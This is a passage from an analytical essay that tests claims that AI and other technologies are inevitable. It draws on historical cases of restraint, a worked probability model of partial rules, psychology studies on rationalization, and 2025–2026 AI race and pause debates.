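This claim is about particular rivals, so it is easier to check than a theory of history. It is sometimes true. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about experiments that might lead to an atomic bomb, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway. American physicists began withholding papers the next year, and Grace counts this among the ways people have slowed a dangerous technology. But the silence also alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that the papers had stopped and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme.

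Restraint has failed in other ways. In 1899 the main European powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which were not projectiles, and its enemies soon used gas too. Maas mentions a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan. Historians dispute how complete it was, but the government kept guns scarce for a long time while no foreign army was near. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese rulers rushed to buy modern weapons.

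A claim of inevitability can also be wrong. American and British scientists worked on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. German officials had concluded by 1942 that they could not build a bomb in time for the war, and the Allies found evidence of this in late 1944. Joseph Rotblat is the only physicist known to have left the Allied project for that reason. The United States finished the bomb and used it on Japan, and the Soviet Union then hurried to build its own, so the mistaken belief about Germany helped to start an arms race with the Soviet Union.

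Even when the claim is true, "others" may mean a few countries or nearly all of them. President Kennedy said in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which were abandoned. Some governments gave up because of cost or an ally's protection, so self-denial explains only part of this. Still, a world with nine nuclear powers is less dangerous than one with twenty-five. Someone who said in 1950 that other countries would surely get the bomb would have been right, but that was no reason to stop trying to limit the number.

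### "It has already begun"

Development of a technology can stop after it has begun. The United States spent about fifteen years and a billion dollars on nuclear-powered aircraft, and flew a bomber with a working reactor on board, before Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961. Maas attributes the end of such aircraft to risk and cost. Some of his other cases are weaker evidence. For example, the United States also put a cloud of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals and then abandoned the idea, but communications satellites soon did the job better.

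The Center for Genetics and Society's *False Inevitabilities and Irrational Exuberance* makes the same objection to the claim that heritable genome editing is inevitable, noting that inventors have often developed technologies that nobody deployed.

The argument that a technology is inevitable because it has already begun is stronger when the steps taken cannot be undone. If a company publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, and regulators will not be able to recover every copy later, even with a new law. A company that has trained a model but kept it on its own computers can still delete it. Anyone who says that AI has already begun should therefore have to say which step people have taken and whether they can reverse it. Usually only some steps are irreversible, and debate about the rest can continue.

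### "It will come eventually"

This claim is the hardest to refute because it sets no date, and for the same reason it is the least useful for deciding what to do now. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force that is not zero as unlimited, so that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". She admits that this may be unfair, but the people she describes include some of those who fear AI most, who call slowing it down futile because everyone would probably die a few years later. Most medicine also only postpones death, yet few people consider it futile.

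A delay is worth having if people use it, for example to develop safeguards or pass laws, but it also has drawbacks. Grace reports that the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Trials would not have prevented all of those deaths, since a vaccine might have failed. But the case shows that a society can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and that doing so can be wrong.

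Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chip companies later used his prediction as a schedule, and each invested to keep up because it expected its rivals to do the same. If people believe a kind of AI is certain to arrive, investors fund it, students train to build it, and officials stop drafting laws against it. Its arrival is then poor evidence that nobody could have prevented it. Alarming forecasts may instead help prevent what they predict. The nuclear war that the novelist C. P. Snow considered nearly certain did not happen, perhaps partly because such warnings frightened people.

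### What a partial rule buys

A small calculation shows how an event can be almost certain and still worth delaying. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that ten organisations could each build a dangerous system, and that each has a 20% chance of going ahead in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one goes ahead within a year is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

Now suppose that a rule cuts the yearly chance to 2% for eight of them, while the other two ignore it. The chance becomes

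1 − (0.98^8 × 0.8^2) ≈ 0.46,

and the expected number that go ahead in the first year falls from 2.0 to 0.56. Over ten years it is still more than 99% likely that somebody goes ahead. A critic who looks only at that last figure will call the rule pointless. But the average wait for the first system has doubled, and far fewer organisations have built one by the end of the decade.

| Rule | At least one in the first year | Expected number in the first year | Average wait for the first | Expected number after ten years |
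|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89% | 2.0 | 1.1 years | 8.9 |
| Eight obey | 46% | 0.56 | 2.2 years | 3.2 |
| Eight obey, and the other two double their chance to 40% | 69% | 0.96 | 1.4 years | 3.5 |
| All ten obey | 18% | 0.2 | 5.5 years | 1.8 |

Critics of a partial rule often say that the work will move to those who ignore it. In this example, each of the two holdouts would have to raise its yearly chance of building the system from 20% to about 64% for the first system to arrive as early as it would without the rule. Bringing the holdouts into the rule would delay the first system much more than tightening the rule for the other eight, which is a good reason to work on treaties.

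The case against the rule is stronger if the two holdouts are also the most reckless. Suppose that a careful organisation's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a reckless one's has a 30% chance. Without the rule, a reckless organisation is first 20% of the time, and the risk from the first system is 10%. With the rule, a reckless organisation is first nearly three-quarters of the time, and the risk rises to about 23%. If the first system determines the outcome, perhaps because its owner can stop all the others, the rule gains about a year but more than doubles the risk of disaster.

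If instead every system carries its own risk, the rule reduces the expected number of disasters from 0.89 to 0.61. Without the rule, nearly nine organisations go ahead in ten years. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is about which of these two assumptions is closer to the truth, and "it will come eventually" does not help anyone choose between them.

The example also assumes that the organisations decide independently. If one success made the other nine abandon the rule, the delay before the first system would be the same but most of the reduction in numbers would disappear.

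### How often people have held back

Several researchers have collected cases in which people gave up a promising technology. Maas listed about 160 candidates, though he said many needed much more analysis. They include radiological weapons, weather control in war and Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they rarely hear about weapons that nobody built.

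A long list of abandoned technologies is weaker evidence against inevitability than it seems, because a government may have dropped a weapon that would not have worked. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost out partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but their heavy batteries and short range are at least as good an explanation.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, counting only cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology and held back because of harm to others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises studies of nuclear power, trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering (cooling the planet on purpose, for example by reflecting sunlight). AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* page puts the value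 of geoengineering at between one and ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century. But no single country would receive all of that benefit, whereas an AI company can charge for its model.

Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. Governments found it easier to abandon technologies that took many steps to build and made no money until the last one, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI has these features weakly or not at all. It makes money at every stage, and many companies and countries work on it. So the history disproves the general claim that nobody ever holds back, but it gives only modest support to the hope that people will hold back on AI.

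### Why certainty might persuade people

Psychologists have tested whether people come to like what they cannot avoid. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, had 76 undergraduates read that experts had concluded that lower city speed limits would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. Another group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students told the law was certain liked it more than the control group did, and students told it was likely liked it less. Both effects came from the frequent drivers, who had something to lose.

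The second experiment tested how 258 American adults responded to a ban on using phones while driving. Some read about a ban in the United States and others about one in India. When the ban was certain, people who would have to obey it valued phone use less than those who read about India. When the ban was uncertain, they valued phone use more, even if the chance of the ban failing was quite small. The comparison with India makes it unlikely that people simply took a definite law as a sign that the ban was sensible.

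These experiments were small. The first had about 25 people in each group, and the students' dislike of the uncertain law fell just short of statistical significance. The second had about 32 people in each of eight groups. The restrictions were also imaginary, or at least new to the participants, who answered questions online a few minutes later.

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) tested the idea on real events. In San Francisco, people surveyed the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect were more favourable to it than people surveyed the Tuesday before. In Ontario, smokers were surveyed before and after a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and the second time they recalled doing less of their smoking there than they had first reported. Laurin suspects that they were playing down how much they had lost, though some may just have been reluctant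 to admit to something now illegal. The third study, whose design and analysis she registered in advance, surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved, even among people who had preferred another candidate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

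No independent group seems to have published a direct replication of the 2012 experiments, though the publication list of Laurin's own MAGIC Lab includes a 2013 follow-up by the same three researchers and a colleague. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) discusses the failure of the largest multi-laboratory attempt to reproduce a related, long-accepted effect, that people who agree to argue against their own opinions then change those opinions to match. That attempt did not test Laurin's idea, but both ideas belong to a family of theories about how people justify what has happened to them. The size of Laurin's effect also seems to vary by subject. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court protected them in 1973, while the Court's decision on same-sex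 marriage moved opinion less.

The 2012 experiments concerned laws that restrict people, so the findings may not apply to technology. If they do, telling people that AI will certainly take over their work might make them mind it less, without giving them any reason to think it good. Telling them that it very probably will could make them resist it more. The effect would help a firm ban as much as it would help a technology, since drivers in the experiments viewed a restriction more favorably when they thought it was settled.

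### Racing and pacing in 2025 and 2026

Officials who argued against limits on AI in these years mostly relied on the claim about rivals. In February 2025 the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by hand-wringing about safety. That July the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Companies used the same argument. Google cited global competition when it dropped its list of forbidden uses, and Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its lead over competitors.

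A race argument assumes that rivals will develop a technology just as fast whatever we do. The nuclear example suggests asking what evidence supports this assumption. American officials can point to heavy Chinese investment in AI, which is good evidence that China wants the technology. That investment is weaker evidence that China would refuse a mutual limit, because a country that expects its rival to race will invest heavily even if it would prefer that neither did. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to talk about the most powerful AI, but apparently neither has publicly offered the other a specific limit on training.

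Some of the people developing AI have asked for a way to slow down. On 29 July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that AI abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to pace such work deliberately. The request is vague, as Clarke (2026) says in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, because the signatories named no speed and no authority to set one. But they drew a different conclusion from the nearness of the technology than Vance did, treating it as a reason to develop a way to slow down.

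Two weeks earlier, participants in a conference of Nobel laureates and AI experts had issued the Rome Declaration. Clarke reports that they asked for measures to prevent AI from improving itself fully automatically "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". Both groups asked for the ability to stop AI development, but neither asked for it to stop. That ability would at least keep open the question of whether to stop. The danger is that governments spend years designing a way to stop it and never discuss when to use it, as happened with the pathway for editing embryos.

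Dario Amodei calls a stop infeasible but wants the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted or delayed training in 2026, for between 11 days and six weeks, so a single company can pause briefly. "Infeasible" can therefore only mean that nobody could make every developer stop for long.

These pauses are decent evidence that a company in a race can stop at least briefly. OpenAI began releasing Astra about two weeks after announcing its first pause. But they are poor evidence about a long halt, because each company chose its own pause and ended it when it liked, and a rival can gain little in 11 days. A year-long pause would put a company at a far greater disadvantage, and nobody has tried one.

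### When the forecast is right

People who call a technology inevitable are often trying to be realistic, and planners need realism. An electricity company has to decide now whether to build power stations for data centres that may open in 2030. A school has to decide how to set homework when pupils have chatbots. If officials refuse to discuss how a technology should be introduced because they hope it won't arrive, it may arrive with no rules in place, which is probably the worst outcome for many technologies.

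Planning for something does not require accepting it. Many governments that prohibit heroin also pay for clean needles, because they expect some people to inject it anyway and want fewer of them to catch HIV. Opponents argue that this sends the wrong message, but governments have kept both policies for decades. In the same way, a country could prepare to care for children born abroad with edited genes while banning the practice in its own clinics.

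A forecast is most useful to planners when the forecaster gives a date and a probability, and says what would change them. "There is a 70% chance of this by 2030 under present laws, and 30% if the five largest developers agree to wait" leaves open both whether it will happen and whether to try to prevent it. Somebody who says that no law would make any difference is making a much stronger claim, that the probability is the same with or without the law, and should have to show why. It is also fair to ask whether the forecast covers one developer or all of them, and whether people would still go ahead if they did not expect everyone else to.

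### Closing windows and absolute bans

Advocates of red lines have to answer the same questions. They often say that time to act is running out, which is a forecast that a ban will be impossible after some date. If governments believe it, they may adopt a ban before anyone has worked out what it should cover. The phrase "no longer if" in the OECD article encourages the same haste.

History gives some reason to doubt claims that the chance to act will soon be lost. Governments banned the possession of chemical weapons in a treaty that took effect 82 years after Ypres, and they phased out CFCs after industry had used them for half a century. Acting earlier would have prevented much harm in both cases, but governments could still act. The claim is more convincing for published model weights and for mirror bacteria, since an organism that spread in the wild could not be recalled. Advocates should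 therefore say exactly what would become impossible, and why. The organisers of the Global Call said only that waiting would leave less room to act, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend. If their deadline passes at the end of 2026 without an agreement, governments will still be able to make one in 2027, though perhaps on worse terms.

An absolute ban can end debate even more thoroughly than a deadline, because its makers decide that no later evidence will matter. That is consistent if they think the act is wrong in itself. Someone who opposes letting a machine decide on a nuclear strike because humans should answer for such decisions has no reason to schedule a review in five years. But if they object because the machine might make mistakes, evidence about mistakes is relevant, and a ban that nobody may reopen commits them to ignoring it. The American rider on heritable editing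 comes close to such a ban, although Congress has to renew it each year.

Supporters of a permanent ban can reply with the argument for precommitment, which may well be right for the gravest dangers. But that argument is about how people behave under pressure, so they can make it openly without claiming that the ban is inevitable or that this is the last chance to adopt it.
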